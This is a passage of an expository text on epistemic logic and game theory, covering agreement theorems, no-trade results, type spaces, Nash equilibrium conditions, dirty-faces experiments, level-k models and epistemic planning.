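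Agreement may take a long time. For any number *n*, there is an example in which two people repeat the same conflicting posteriors for *n* − 1 steps and then agree. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) proved that almost any finite sequence of announced probabilities could come from two perfectly rational people with a common prior. For example, both might announce 1/4 for several rounds and then jump to 3/4. The only restriction is that when one announces 0 or 1, the other must agree at once. A transcript of such an exchange is therefore weak evidence that the speakers were irrational.

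The posterior they agree on may also be worse than the one they would reach by sharing their evidence. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong gives the example of two people who each roll a fair die in secret. Whatever they roll, both assign probability 1/6 to having rolled the same number. This is common knowledge, so announcing it changes nothing, although they could find out by telling each other their numbers. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that such cases are rare. If the dice are slightly uneven, each number leads to a slightly different posterior, and announcing the posterior reveals the roll. But real listeners would need to know the exact odds and notice the difference between 16.8% and 17.0%, so the reviewer concludes that people should share what they have observed.

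In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) proved that people who are close to agreement are also close to the estimate they would reach by pooling their information, if that information has diminishing returns. The dice are the opposite case, because one roll is worthless alone but decisive when combined with the other.

### How long the conversation takes

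Aaronson's *The Complexity of Agreement* (2005) gives evidence against his own suspicion that rational people disagree because reaching agreement would take too long. Suppose two people want their estimates of some number between 0 and 1 to be within *ε* of each other with probability at least 1 − *δ*. If they take turns announcing their estimates, they need at most 1/(*δε²*) messages, however much each knows. For example, getting within 1/4 with probability at least 3/4 takes at most 64 messages.

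The proof tracks the squared estimate, averaged over all states according to the prior. After Ann announces her estimate, Bob forms a new one from what her number reveals and what he already knew. The average square of his new estimate exceeds that of hers by exactly the average squared difference between them. So as long as the estimates differ by more than *ε* with probability at least *δ*, every message raises the average square by more than *δε²*. The average square can't exceed 1 because the estimates never do, so there can be at most 1/(*δε²*) such increases.

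The probability in this guarantee comes from the shared prior, so if the prior is badly wrong about the world, agreement may take much longer in the actual state. The calculations are also demanding. Aaronson found a way for people with limited computing power to imitate the exchange, but its running time grows exponentially in 1/(*δ³ε⁶*), and he considered it impractical. When people announce the action they think best instead of a probability, the exchange can become arbitrarily long even in games of low communication complexity, according to *Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026).

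When two people with a common prior exchange estimates, each should expect the other's reply to match their own estimate on average. Few people expect this when they enter an ordinary argument. Suppose Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of existing by 2050, and Ann replies that she gives them 90%. Bob's new estimate might be 85% or 95%, but Ann should expect it to be 90% on average, since she has no reason to think his evidence will move him above her estimate rather than below it.

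### Why the two should not bet

Before they talk, Ann and Bob in the nine-state example have posteriors of 1/3 and 1/2, so a bet looks attractive. Suppose Ann offers to sell Bob a ticket for 40 cents. It pays $1 if the event has happened, so it is worth about 33 cents to her and 50 cents to him. She would make this offer in every state, so Bob learns nothing from it. But Bob would accept it only in states 1 to 4. If the state were 4, Ann would learn from his acceptance that she was certain to lose, and she would withdraw. If she confirms the sale instead, Bob can rule out state 4. The ticket is now worth only 33 cents to him, so he withdraws.

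The same thing happens with any such bet. If it is common knowledge that Ann and Bob both expect to gain, adding up each person's cells shows that each gains on average over *M*. But whatever one wins the other loses, so they can't both gain on average.

Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey proved a general version, the no-trade theorem, in 1982. They assumed that traders have a common prior, do not like risk for its own sake, and have already made every trade that would benefit them all before any private information arrives. Under these assumptions, new private information can't lead to a trade that everyone strictly prefers if those preferences are common knowledge. People can still trade for other reasons. For example, a farmer may sell wheat in advance to avoid the risk of a low price. But many people buy shares because they think they know better than the seller. In those trades, at least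 one assumption must fail, perhaps because the buyer and seller started from different priors or the buyer underestimates what the seller knows.

### Types

Ann may be uncertain about Bob's beliefs, including his beliefs about her beliefs. Writing this down directly would take an infinite list of her probabilities for what Bob will do, for what he thinks she will do, and so on. Such a list is called a belief hierarchy. In papers published in 1967 and 1968, the economist John Harsanyi represented it compactly by giving each player a set of possible types. Each type has a single probability distribution over the other players' types and choices (and, in Harsanyi's own use, over unknown payoffs). One can calculate every level of the hierarchy from these distributions.

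An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy can be told about two cafés. Ann and Bob want to meet but can't call each other. They each get 3 if both go to the river café, 1 if both go to the station café, and 0 if they miss each other. Ann has only one type. Bob may be confident, in which case he is certain that she will go to the river, or doubtful, in which case he gives this only 20% and the station 80%. Ann's distribution is as follows:

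| | Bob goes to the river | Bob goes to the station |
|---|---|---|
| Bob is confident | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bob is doubtful | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Adding up the columns gives her first-order belief that Bob will go to the river with probability 0.9. She therefore expects 2.7 from the river and 0.1 from the station, so she goes to the river. Adding up the rows gives a second-order belief, that Bob is as likely to be certain she will go to the river as he is to think the chance is only 20%.

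The table also shows that Ann doubts Bob's rationality. If he is doubtful, he expects 0.6 from the river and 0.8 from the station, so he should go to the station. But Ann gives probability 0.4 to his being doubtful and going to the river anyway. The row and column totals alone would not show this, because judging whether someone is rational requires knowing which choice goes with which belief.

Jean-François Mertens and Shmuel Zamir proved in 1985 that, under some technical conditions, Harsanyi's method leaves out no coherent beliefs. A hierarchy is coherent if its levels don't contradict each other. For example, if Ann's second-order beliefs imply a 90% chance that Bob goes to the river, her first-order beliefs must imply the same chance. Mertens and Zamir built a single space from all the coherent hierarchies in which everyone takes everyone's coherence for granted. They showed that each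 hierarchy determines one probability distribution over the basic facts and the other players' hierarchies, so each can serve as a type. This "universal" type space includes the beliefs from every smaller one. With some qualifications, partition models of knowledge have no such universal model.

In practice, modellers use small type spaces, which build in assumptions. The café model has only one type for Ann, so Bob is certain what all her beliefs are. The number of beliefs a model can contain is also limited. Suppose Ann believes that Bob's strongest belief, the one that implies all his others, is "Ann believes that my strongest belief is wrong." If she believes that it is wrong, she is aware of this, so she thinks that Bob is right, which is a contradiction. If she doesn't, she is aware of that too, so she thinks that Bob is wrong, which is again a contradiction. Adam Brandenburger and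 H. Jerome Keisler used this paradox in 2006 to prove that no model can have a type for every strongest belief that can be described in its own first-order language.

### Rationality and dominated strategies

Game theorists call a player rational if no other choice would give a higher expected payoff according to that player's beliefs. Those beliefs need not be sensible, so rationality alone predicts little. Predictions become stronger when the players also believe that the others are rational. In the following game, the first number in each cell is Ann's payoff and the second is Bob's.

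| | Bob: left | Bob: centre | Bob: right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: top | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: middle | 1, 1 | 3, 3 | 1, 0 |
| Ann: bottom | 0, 4 | 0, 0 | 4, 0 |

1. Whatever Ann does, Bob gets more from left than from right. Right is strictly dominated, so if Bob is rational he won't choose it.
2. Ann might choose bottom in the hope of getting 4. But if she believes that Bob is rational, she gives right probability 0. Bottom then gives her 0 and top gives her at least 1, so she won't choose bottom.
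3. If Bob believes all this about Ann, he gives bottom probability 0. Left is still best for him if she chooses top, and centre if she chooses middle, so the elimination stops.

Each round uses one more level of belief about rationality. If the players are rational and this is common belief, their choices must survive every round of iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies. Conversely, any combination of choices that survives can occur in some model where these conditions hold. The result doesn't require a common prior, and the players' beliefs about each other's choices can be wrong. It assumes that the players know the payoffs and follow the reasoning for as many rounds as it takes, which people in experiments often don't.

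The proof relies on the fact that a choice is strictly dominated (by another choice or by a random mixture of choices) if and only if no belief would make it the best one. This holds only if players think that their own choice doesn't affect what the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, and a player who defects against a cooperator gets 4 while the other gets 0, so defecting strictly dominates cooperating. But if Ann thinks that Bob will match whatever she chooses, she expects 3 from cooperating and 1 from defecting.

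With three or more players, the model must also allow a player to believe that the others' choices are correlated. Suppose Charles gets 3 from *x* if Ann chooses up, 3 from *z* if she chooses down, and 2 from *y* if Ann and Bob choose either up and left or down and right. Otherwise he gets 0. If he gives those two combinations probability 1/2 each, he expects 2 from *y* and 1.5 from either *x* or *z*. But *y* is never his best choice if he thinks that Ann and Bob choose independently. He can think their choices are correlated without suspecting them of communicating, since they may have read the same book on strategy.

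Games in which players take turns raise a further problem. Suppose Ann can stop the game or continue, then Bob can, and then Ann again, and whoever moves does better by stopping now than by continuing and letting the other stop next. Stopping is also best for Ann at her last move. Bob should therefore stop before she gets there, so Ann should stop at once. This reasoning from the last move back to the first is called backward induction. But if Ann continues at her first move, she does something Bob was certain a rational player would not do. He should stop if he thinks it was a slip, but if he concludes that she will continue again, he may do better by continuing too, and Ann may have expected that when she continued.

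The prediction depends on how players revise their beliefs after a surprise, as Sally had to when she heard that the marble had moved. *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* contrasts Aumann's 1995 proof that common knowledge of rationality implies backward induction with results by Philip Reny and Elchanan Ben-Porath that common certainty, which unlike knowledge can be mistaken, does not.

### Conditions for Nash equilibrium

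Elimination doesn't help in the café game, because neither café is dominated. Even if their rationality is common belief, Ann may go to the river and Bob to the station, each expecting to find the other there. This can't happen in a Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to what the others actually do. Both going to the river is a Nash equilibrium, and so is both going to the station.

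In 1995, Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger worked out what players must know for an equilibrium to result. They call the probabilities a player assigns to the other players' choices a conjecture.

| Result | What the players must know | Common prior needed? |
|---|---|---|
| The choices form a Nash equilibrium | Each is rational and knows what the others choose | No |
| Two players' conjectures form a Nash equilibrium | Each player's payoffs, rationality and conjecture are mutual knowledge | No |
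| The conjectures of three or more players form a Nash equilibrium | Payoffs and rationality are mutual knowledge, and conjectures are common knowledge | Yes |

The result about choices follows directly from the definition, since a rational player who knows what the others will do responds as well as possible. In the result about two players' conjectures, Bob knows Ann's payoffs, her conjecture about him, and that she is rational, so any choice he thinks she might make must be a best response to her conjecture. Likewise, any choice she thinks he might make must be a best response to his. If we read the conjectures as random strategies, each gives positive probability only to best responses to the other, which is what a Nash equilibrium in random strategies requires. Surprisingly, the argument doesn't need common knowledge of rationality.

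The equilibrium here describes what the players expect of each other, and their actual choices may not match it. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins if the coins match, and the other wins if they differ. In equilibrium, each player thinks the other is equally likely to show heads or tails. Neither has to choose at random for this to hold, and since both choices are then equally good, any combination can occur.

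With three players, Ann and Bob might have different conjectures about Carol, which leaves no single strategy for her in the equilibrium. The result for larger groups therefore assumes a common prior and common knowledge of the conjectures. Together, these make Ann and Bob agree about Carol, by the same argument as in the agreement theorem. For any number of players, the demanding condition is knowledge of each other's conjectures. Rationality alone doesn't provide it, though people who have met at the river every Friday for years might have it.

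### The dispute over the common prior

Harsanyi argued that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann called this the Harsanyi doctrine. He conceded that his theorem might count against it, because people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. But he didn't think such disagreement was conclusive, since they may suspect each other of systematic biases in judging the evidence.

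Aaronson gives a further argument for the doctrine. If two people have different priors, something must have caused the difference, such as their teachers or their friends. Before that influence they had the same prior, so the difference comes from experience. Once all such influences are accounted for, only their genes can explain any remaining difference, and it is hard to see why someone should trust an opinion that they would have rejected with different genes. But someone who finds this convincing still doesn't know which prior to adopt instead. The argument may be a reason to trust one's own prior less, but not a reason to expect that everyone has the same one.

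Stephen Morris examined the arguments for assuming a common prior in 1995 and found them weaker than the assumption's popularity among economists suggested. The standard theory of rational choice requires each person's probabilities to be consistent with one another, but not with anyone else's. Shared experience can bring people's probabilities together, but people have little shared experience of events that rarely happen. Some economists feared that without a common prior a model could explain anything. Morris replied that models with different priors can also make definite predictions, and that they are useful for studying speculation.

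Faruk Gul questioned in 1998 whether the assumption has a clear meaning. In the coin story, one can ask what Ann and Bob believed before Ann looked. But a belief hierarchy describes only what people believe now, and there may never have been a time when they had no private information. In that case the prior is just a mathematical device for representing their current beliefs, and it is unclear why rational people should have to share one.

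Aumann replied the same year that the common prior assumption can be expressed in terms of the players' current beliefs. One way uses a converse of the no-trade theorem, which Morris and others proved in several versions. In a finite model, the players' posteriors could have come from a common prior if and only if there is no zero-sum bet from which every player expects to gain in every state. Assuming a common prior therefore amounts to claiming that no such bet exists given the players' current beliefs.

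This answers Gul's objection about meaning, but it doesn't show that rational people must have a common prior. Suppose two friends have watched the same horse all season and told each other everything they know about it. They still disagree about its chances, so they make a bet. Harsanyi would conclude that at least one of them has made a mistake, while on Morris's view both may be rational.

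## Predicting people whose reasoning is limited

The models so far assume that people draw every conclusion their information supports, whether or not they start from the same prior. This idealisation, called logical omniscience, is built into Kripke models and is a large part of why epistemic logic predicts human behaviour badly.

### How the model makes everyone a perfect reasoner

Suppose that *ψ* follows logically from *φ*, so that *ψ* is true in every possible world where *φ* is. If Ann knows *φ*, then *φ* is true in every world that her links lead to. Since *ψ* is also true in all of those worlds, she knows *ψ* by the truth condition for knowledge. The argument works for both knowledge and belief, and for any set of links, so redrawing them doesn't avoid this result. Someone who knows the rules of arithmetic would therefore know the prime factors of every 300-digit number.

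The argument applies at every world, so it is also common knowledge in the model that everyone reasons perfectly. The muddy children rely on this whenever they learn something from another child standing still.

*Logical Omniscience at the Laboratory* (Bayer and Renou, 2016) quotes Alan Turing's remark that the assumption of logical omniscience, that people immediately see every consequence of what they know, is often very useful, but that people too easily forget it is false. In the muddy children puzzle, the assumption implies that everybody steps forward at the right request, whether two children are muddy or forty. Experiments have found three things this prediction leaves out: people differ from one another, they improve with practice, and they find long chains of reasoning harder than short ones.

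### Repairs and their costs

In 1988 Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern proposed adding a list to the model, for each person at each world, of the sentences that the person is aware of. People know a sentence explicitly only if it is true in every world they can't rule out and is also on their list. If "I am muddy" is missing from Amy's list at the second request, she has all the information she needs but hasn't drawn the conclusion. But the modeller has to write the list, and so must already know what Amy will fail to work out. The modeller can restrict the lists by a rule, for example that people are aware of every sentence built from concepts they have. This gives sensible results for someone who has never heard of genes. Amy, however, has the concepts of mud and of other children, so under this rule she is again a perfect reasoner about the puzzle.

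Another repair, which Hintikka defended in 1975, adds impossible worlds, in which the laws of logic can fail. When Amy and Ben are muddy, Ben can't rule out that he is clean and that Amy sees two clean faces. We can add a second version of that world, in which Amy sees two clean faces, has heard the father, and still doesn't know that she is muddy. When nobody steps forward, the update deletes the ordinary version but not the impossible one, so Ben doesn't learn that he is muddy. If impossible worlds can break any rule, knowing one thing never implies knowing another, and the model predicts nothing. But requiring them to respect every simple step of reasoning brings back omniscience, because long proofs consist of simple steps.

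Logicians can also limit the depth of reasoning directly, by giving each person a maximum order of belief or a maximum number of inferences. A muddy child with a limit of two steps solves the puzzle if one or two children are muddy, but not if three are. This approach is the easiest to test, but it treats all steps as equally hard. It also makes the logic less tidy. For example, axiom 4 fails at the limit, because someone restricted to second-order knowledge can't know that she knows a second-order fact.

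All of these logics can describe a person who misses a conclusion, but predicting with them requires first finding out which conclusions people miss.

### The puzzle played for money

Economists have done this with a version of the muddy children puzzle called the dirty faces game. *Behavior and Learning in the “Dirty Faces” Game* (Weber, 2001) reported the first experiment with it. A computer gives each of two or three players a type, X for dirty or O for clean. As in the puzzle, players see everyone's type but their own and hear whether anyone is X. In each round they either claim to be X or wait. The game ends when somebody claims to be X or after as many rounds as there are players. A correct claim earns money, a false one loses more, and waiting until the end earns nothing.

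The number of steps of reasoning a player needs is one more than the number of dirty faces she sees. In a pair, a player who sees a clean face needs one step and should claim to be dirty at once. A player who sees a dirty face should wait, and if her partner waits too, she should claim to be dirty in the second round. When both players were dirty, only 53% of Weber's subjects, who were students at UCLA and Caltech, did so. The economist Colin Camerer pointed out that Caltech selects for skill at such puzzles and that its students know this about each other, so he thought most people would probably do no better.

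Bayer and Chan (2007), in *The Dirty Faces Game Revisited*, objected to the payoffs in Weber's game. A correct claim earns the same in every round, so a player who already knows she is dirty loses nothing by waiting. If she might wait even when she knows, her partner can't conclude much from her silence, and some of the choices Weber counted as mistakes could be rational. Bayer and Chan therefore reduced all payoffs by 20% with each round.

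*Iterative Rationality in the Dirty Faces Game* (Chan, 2007) reports results for 90 students in Adelaide, who each played fourteen games. The new payoffs made little difference in pairs, where 56% of players claimed in the second round when both were dirty. In groups of three, the success rate for two steps was 40% with the waiting cost and 11% without it. The objection was right in theory and seems to matter in practice for larger groups, but it doesn't explain why nearly half the players in pairs failed.

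Players may also fail because they don't trust their partners. Someone who suspects that her partner is confused has good reason to ignore the partner's silence. To remove this problem, Bayer and Renou gave each of their 249 subjects three computers as partners, and told the subjects that the computers always gave the logically correct answer. Each player wore an imaginary red or white hat, and could answer red, white or "I cannot possibly know". Subjects who played a series of puzzles started with a sum of money and lost A$2.50 for each puzzle they got wrong, and they did so well that the researchers had to get more cash from the bank.

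Grehl and Tutić (2015), in *Experimental Evidence on Iterated Reasoning in Games*, had 269 people in Leipzig play both with a perfectly logical algorithm and with each other. The participants did much worse with the algorithm than Bayer and Renou's participants did.

| Who played | One step | Two steps | Three steps | Four steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people, no cost of waiting (Bayer and Chan) | 87% | 11% | 5% | – |
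| Three people, with a cost of waiting (Bayer and Chan) | 92% | 40% | 19% | – |
| One person with logical computers (Bayer and Renou) | 99% | 75% | 44% | 40% |
| One person with a logical algorithm (Grehl and Tutić) | 95% | 49% | 21% | 12% |
| Four to six people (Grehl and Tutić) | 78% | 70% | 22% | 7% |

### Why the studies disagree

Bayer and Renou attribute the high scores in their experiment to the computers. They think that many players in the earlier experiments could reason well enough but doubted that the others could. Chan found some support for this. Among players who saw exactly one dirty face, 62% acted as the logic predicts in pairs but only 52% in groups of three, although both cases require two steps of reasoning. Group size made no difference among players who saw no dirty face, who didn't depend on anyone else's reasoning. Chan attributes the lower rate in groups of three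 to there being more people to doubt.

Grehl and Tutić tested the same idea on the same people and found that, after controlling for difficulty and practice, it made no difference whether the partners were human or an algorithm. By contrast, Chen, Fong and Lin (2024), in *Measuring higher-order rationality with belief control*, found that people consistently reasoned at higher levels with robots they knew to be rational. Grehl and Tutić suggest that the dirty faces game may be too hard for beginners to get as far as worrying about their partners. That would reconcile the two findings, because doubts about a partner's reasoning matter only to players who can follow that reasoning.

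Practice probably explains much of the gap between the two studies with computer partners, which trust can't explain. Ninety of Bayer and Renou's 249 subjects worked through the same seven puzzles twice, so they account for 1,260 of the 1,599 attempts. Repeating a puzzle raised the chance of success by 9 to 15 percentage points. Another 129 subjects saw only one puzzle, and their chance of success was 25 to 30 points lower than that of subjects who got feedback and saw the puzzles in order of difficulty. Grehl and Tutić withheld feedback to minimize learning.

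The incentives differed too. In Leipzig, a correct answer earned a lottery ticket with a €0.50 prize, and players who said "I don't know" to the very end still got a ticket with a 60% chance of winning. Solving a two-step puzzle at the right moment raised that chance to 95%, which added less than 20 cents to a player's expected winnings.

Some of the disagreement comes from how the studies count players whose game ended early. If another player ends the game with a wrong claim, nobody can tell whether the remaining players would have worked out the answer. Weber counted them as correct if they had made no mistake up to then, while the table's figures for Bayer and Chan exclude them. Chan's thesis reports 52% for two steps and 55% for three in the game with a waiting cost, probably because it includes such players. Including them would also explain the odd result that three steps look no harder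 than two.

Whether a player's own face is clean or dirty also seems to matter. In the Leipzig games with the algorithm, 32% of clean players solved three-step puzzles, compared with 11% of dirty players. A clean player hears the others announce their types and may wonder how they know, whereas a dirty player has to notice that the others haven't announced anything. Bayer and Renou looked for a similar difference among the people who saw one puzzle but didn't find it.

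In all the studies, most people manage one step and success falls sharply after that. The steepness of the fall varies enough between studies that a forecaster who picked the wrong one could be off by a factor of two or more.

### Level-k and cognitive hierarchy

Game theorists model players who stop reasoning early. The usual example is a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. The average cannot exceed 100, so no number above 67 makes sense. If everybody sees that, no number above 44 makes sense either, and repeating the argument forever leaves only 0.

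The level-k model starts from players who don't think about the others at all:

- Level-0 players pick at random, so their average is 50.
- Level-1 players think that everyone else is at level 0, and pick two-thirds of 50, which is 33.
- Level-2 players think that everyone else is at level 1, and pick 22.
- In general, a player at level *k* gives the best response to players at level *k* − 1.

When Rosemarie Nagel ran this game with groups of German students in 1995, the choices clustered around 33 and 22, and very few people chose 0. Later newspaper contests, one with more than 3,000 entries, showed the same two clusters and a third at 0. The winning numbers in three of these contests were between 13 and 17, so readers who worked out the equilibrium and chose 0 lost.

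A cognitive hierarchy model is similar, but its players expect a mixture of all lower levels. They get the relative sizes of those levels right and overlook only players at their own level or above. Modellers usually assume that the levels follow a Poisson distribution, whose only parameter is the average level. With an average of 1.5, a typical estimate, there are three level-1 players for every two level-0 players. A level-2 player therefore expects an average of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and picks 27 instead of 22.

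A player's level doesn't measure how well she can reason. A professor of game theory who expects naive opponents should pick a fairly high number. Some people, though, can't find the best response even when they know exactly how the others will choose. In a control task from *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), 72 people played a game of this kind against nine computers that they knew were choosing at random, and about 82% chose the best response. *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality* (Kneeland, 2015) used games designed to separate people's own rationality from their beliefs about others, and found that 93% of subjects were rational but only 71% were also sure enough of other people's rationality to act on it.

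In both the level-k and cognitive hierarchy models, all players believe that they reason further than everyone else. This is false for most of them, and some surely know it, since a weak chess player doesn't assume her opponent is weaker. *Magic Mirror on the Wall, Who Is the Smartest One of All?* (Halevy, Hoelzemann and Kneeland, 2025) proposes a way to detect people who think their opponent can reason further than they can.

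### A partner who may be answering at random

The same ideas can correct the logic's answer to the puzzle. Suppose you see that your partner's face is dirty, and yours is equally likely to be dirty or clean. You have both heard that at least one face is dirty, and she says nothing in the first round. The logic implies that your face is certainly dirty, since she would have spoken up if she had seen a clean one. Now suppose there is a 30% chance that she is answering at random, in which case she stays silent half the time whatever she sees.

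| Your partner | Your face | Probability that this is the case and she is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Logical | Dirty | 0.7 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.35 |
| Logical | Clean | 0.7 × 0.5 × 0 = 0 |
| Random | Dirty | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075 |
| Random | Clean | 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075 |

The total probability of silence is 0.5, of which 0.425 comes from cases where your face is dirty, so the probability that you are dirty given her silence is 0.425/0.5 = 0.85. In general, if she answers at random with probability *r*, this probability is 1 − *r*/2. The last row of the table has the same role as the impossible world in the repair above, except that it now has a probability.

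The payoffs determine whether the correction changes what you should do. In Chan's experiment, the penalty for a false claim was four times the reward for a correct one, so claiming was worthwhile only if you were more than 80% sure. At 85%, you should still claim. If you thought there was a 50% chance that your partner was answering at random, you would be only 75% sure and should wait.

The 30% here is an assumption, but we can use observed behaviour instead. *Cognitive Hierarchies in Multi-Stage Games of Incomplete Information* (Lin, 2025) gives the frequencies for Bayer and Chan's pairs. Of the players who saw a clean face, 94% claimed at once, and of those who saw a dirty one, 79% correctly waited. Faces in that experiment were dirty with probability 2/3. A silent partner therefore made it about 97% likely that a player's own face was dirty, so claiming was clearly the better choice,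 but only 62% of players in this position claimed. Distrust would have justified waiting only if a player thought her partner was more likely than not to be ignoring what she saw, which was far from true. The players who waited either couldn't make the inference or badly underestimated their partners.

Lin's own experiment shows that the format of the game also matters. He had 118 students in Irvine play in pairs for up to five rounds. Some decided round by round, while others chose a complete plan at the start, such as "wait twice and claim in round three", which a computer carried out. Standard game theory treats these as two versions of the same game. But after a first round of silence, 60% of the players who decided round by round claimed to be dirty, while only 22% of those who planned ahead had chosen to claim at that point.

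A cognitive hierarchy model can produce such a gap because a random player behaves differently in the two versions. If she decides round by round, she is silent in the first round half the time. If she picks one of six plans at random, she is silent in that round five times out of six, because only one plan has her speak up then. Her silence therefore carries less information, and in the example above the probability that your face is dirty falls from 85% to 79%, just too low to justify a claim at Chan's payoffs.

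### Theories of play and models fitted to data

Lin also estimated from Bayer and Chan's data that the average level was about 1.3, and used this to predict how much more often players in Irvine would claim when they decided round by round. For one set of payoffs, he predicted a difference of 31 percentage points and found 31. For four others, he predicted between 3 and 7 points and found at least 30. For the last, he predicted that players would claim 19 points less often round by round, but they claimed 43 points more often. The theory explained why the format mattered, but the level estimated from the Adelaide data predicted behaviour in Irvine poorly.

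Researchers can instead collect a lot of data and have a program find the pattern. For *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning* (2024), Zhu, Peterson and colleagues recorded 93,460 choices by 4,673 people in 2,416 games. In each game two players had two options each, and nobody saw the results until the end. The researchers trained a neural network to predict from the eight payoffs what share of people would choose each option, and tested it on games left out of its training. They then scored other models on a scale where random guessing gets 0% and the neural network gets 100%.

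| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 24% |
| Level-1 reasoning with noise and risk aversion, same settings for every game | 82% |
| Level-2 reasoning, with noise that a network sets for each game | 96% |
| The same, but with the mix of levels also set by a network | 97% |

"Noise" means that people usually choose the better option but sometimes don't, and make more mistakes when the options are close in value. If A is worth *d* points more than B on average, people in the model choose A with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−*ηd*</sup>), where a smaller *η* means more noise. For a difference of 10 points, they choose A 95% of the time if *η* is 0.3 and 73% of the time if *η* is 0.1.

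The level-1 model does surprisingly well, given that its players treat everyone else as random. This is partly because in about two-thirds of the games, at least one player had an option that was better whatever the other did, so that player didn't need to think about anybody's beliefs. The improvement from 82% to 96% comes mainly from letting the noise vary between games, rather than from deeper reasoning about others, and people's own noise mattered more than their beliefs about the noise of others. In other words, how well people work out their own best choice varies more from game to game than how well they predict their opponent.

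Zhu and colleagues used the fitted model to find out what makes a game hard. The features that matter include the number of reasoning steps, how difficult the trade-offs are, and how unequal the payoffs are. They combined these into a complexity index and tested it with about 1,000 new people on 500 new games. People took longer over games with a high index and were less sure of their choices, though both correlations were modest (0.23 and 0.24).

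The comparison favours fitted models because it tests them on games like those they were fitted to. The neural network learned from thousands of similar small games, each played once for at most 50 cents. It predicts what share of a crowd will choose an option, which is easier than predicting what one particular person will do. With little data, or for a new kind of game, a theory with three adjustable numbers is the safer choice. The hybrid models get most of the benefit of both approaches because they take the form of the calculation from theory and fit its numbers to data.

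### What has to come from observation

Logic determines which conclusions a person's information supports, but the share of people who reach a conclusion two steps away has to be measured. In the dirty faces game, it ranges from 11% to 75% depending on partners, payoffs and practice. The probability that a silent partner is confused and the amount of noise in a given game also have to be measured. Level-k models require an assumption about where reasoning starts. In the two-thirds game, players seem to start from 50 because it is the midpoint, but other games may have no obvious starting point, or several.

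Players' motives also have to be learned from observation. In the Leipzig experiment, 24 of the 111 players who saw only clean faces around them said that they didn't know their own type, although the announcement had just told them that somebody was dirty. Hardly anyone gave this answer when playing with the algorithm. Grehl and Tutić suspect that these players understood the puzzle and misled the others for fun. If so, the trick worked on most of their co-players, since 71 of the 92 reasoned correctly from the false answer and announced that they were dirty.

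## Choosing actions to change what someone believes

The Leipzig players who pretended not to know their own type chose their words for the effect on somebody else's beliefs. A model of belief can help someone make this kind of choice. Its update rules compute what people will believe after a given event, so anyone who wants them to believe something can try different events in the model and pick one that leads to that belief.

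### Planning for a state of belief

Automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence, looks for a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal, such as getting a parcel home from the post office. Bolander and Andersen (2011), in *Epistemic planning for single- and multi-agent systems*, extended this to goals about knowledge. A problem in epistemic planning has three parts:

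- a starting state, which is a Kripke model with the actual world marked;
- a finite set of actions, each described by an event model;
- a goal, which is a formula and can mention what people know or believe.

A plan is a finite sequence of these actions that makes the goal true. Each action's precondition must hold when its turn comes.

Suppose Dana has ordered a leaving present for her colleague Omar, and it has arrived at reception. She is travelling, so she wants Priya to collect it without Omar finding out. Neither Priya nor Omar knows whether it has arrived. Three actions are available:

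1. Dana mentions on the team call that the present is there, and everyone hears.
2. Dana phones Priya and tells her. Omar thinks that nothing is happening.
3. Priya collects the present, which she can do only if she believes it has arrived. Omar works on another floor and doesn't notice.

The goal is that Priya has the present and Omar doesn't believe it has arrived. A planner tries single actions first and then sequences of two. Priya can't start by collecting the present, because she doesn't know it is there. If Dana mentions it on the team call, Omar will know it has arrived, and none of the three actions can undo that. The phone call produces a model with three worlds, as Ann's secret look at the coin did. In the actual world, the present has arrived and Priya knows. Omar's links lead to the other two worlds, where nobody has phoned. The present has arrived in one of them but not in the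 other, so Omar doesn't believe it has arrived, and he believes that Priya doesn't know either. Priya can now collect it, so phoning her and then having her collect it is a plan.

The goal can also require that people not know what others know. *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning*, by Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber, gives an example in which two people should both learn a fact without either knowing that the other knows it. The plan is to tell one privately, then the other. The manager who emailed ten people a deadline with their addresses hidden got the same result with one message.

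Planners often lack information they need. *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, 2017) describes a father who has to fetch his daughter's birthday present from one of two post offices and doesn't know which. He knows he will find out when he gets to the first office, so his plan can branch, with him going home if he has the present and trying the second office if he doesn't. He could also phone a clerk and ask where the present is, or just tell her what he is trying to do. She knows where it is and that he doesn't, so if she adopts his goal, she will tell him without being asked. To keep the present a surprise, he has to wrap it at the post office if his daughter is at home. A planner can work this out if, in the event model for wrapping, who sees the wrapping depends on who is in the room.

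### When no program can find every plan

If only one person's knowledge matters and it satisfies S5, a planner can always find out whether a plan exists. With a finite list of facts, one person can be in only finitely many different states of knowledge, so the planner can go through them all.

With two or more people there may be no such limit, because they can know things about each other's knowledge to any depth. *DEL-based Epistemic Planning* (Bolander, Charrier and colleagues, 2020) shows this with the two generals. Its version has only two actions, sending the messenger over and sending him back, and each delivery makes the model one world larger. No number of deliveries produces common knowledge, so a planner that seeks it by trying longer and longer sequences will never stop.

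Bolander and Andersen proved that no program can determine, for every planning problem, whether a plan exists. They turned any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, into a planning problem. Each world stands for one cell of the machine's tape. The links between neighbouring cells belong alternately to two people, which keeps the cells in order, because one person's links alone would lump them all together. Each action carries out one step of the machine, and the goal is to reach a state in which it has halted. A program that could always determine whether a plan exists could therefore determine whether any given machine halts, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936. A planner can still find a plan whenever there is one by trying all sequences of actions in order of length, but it may search forever when there is none.

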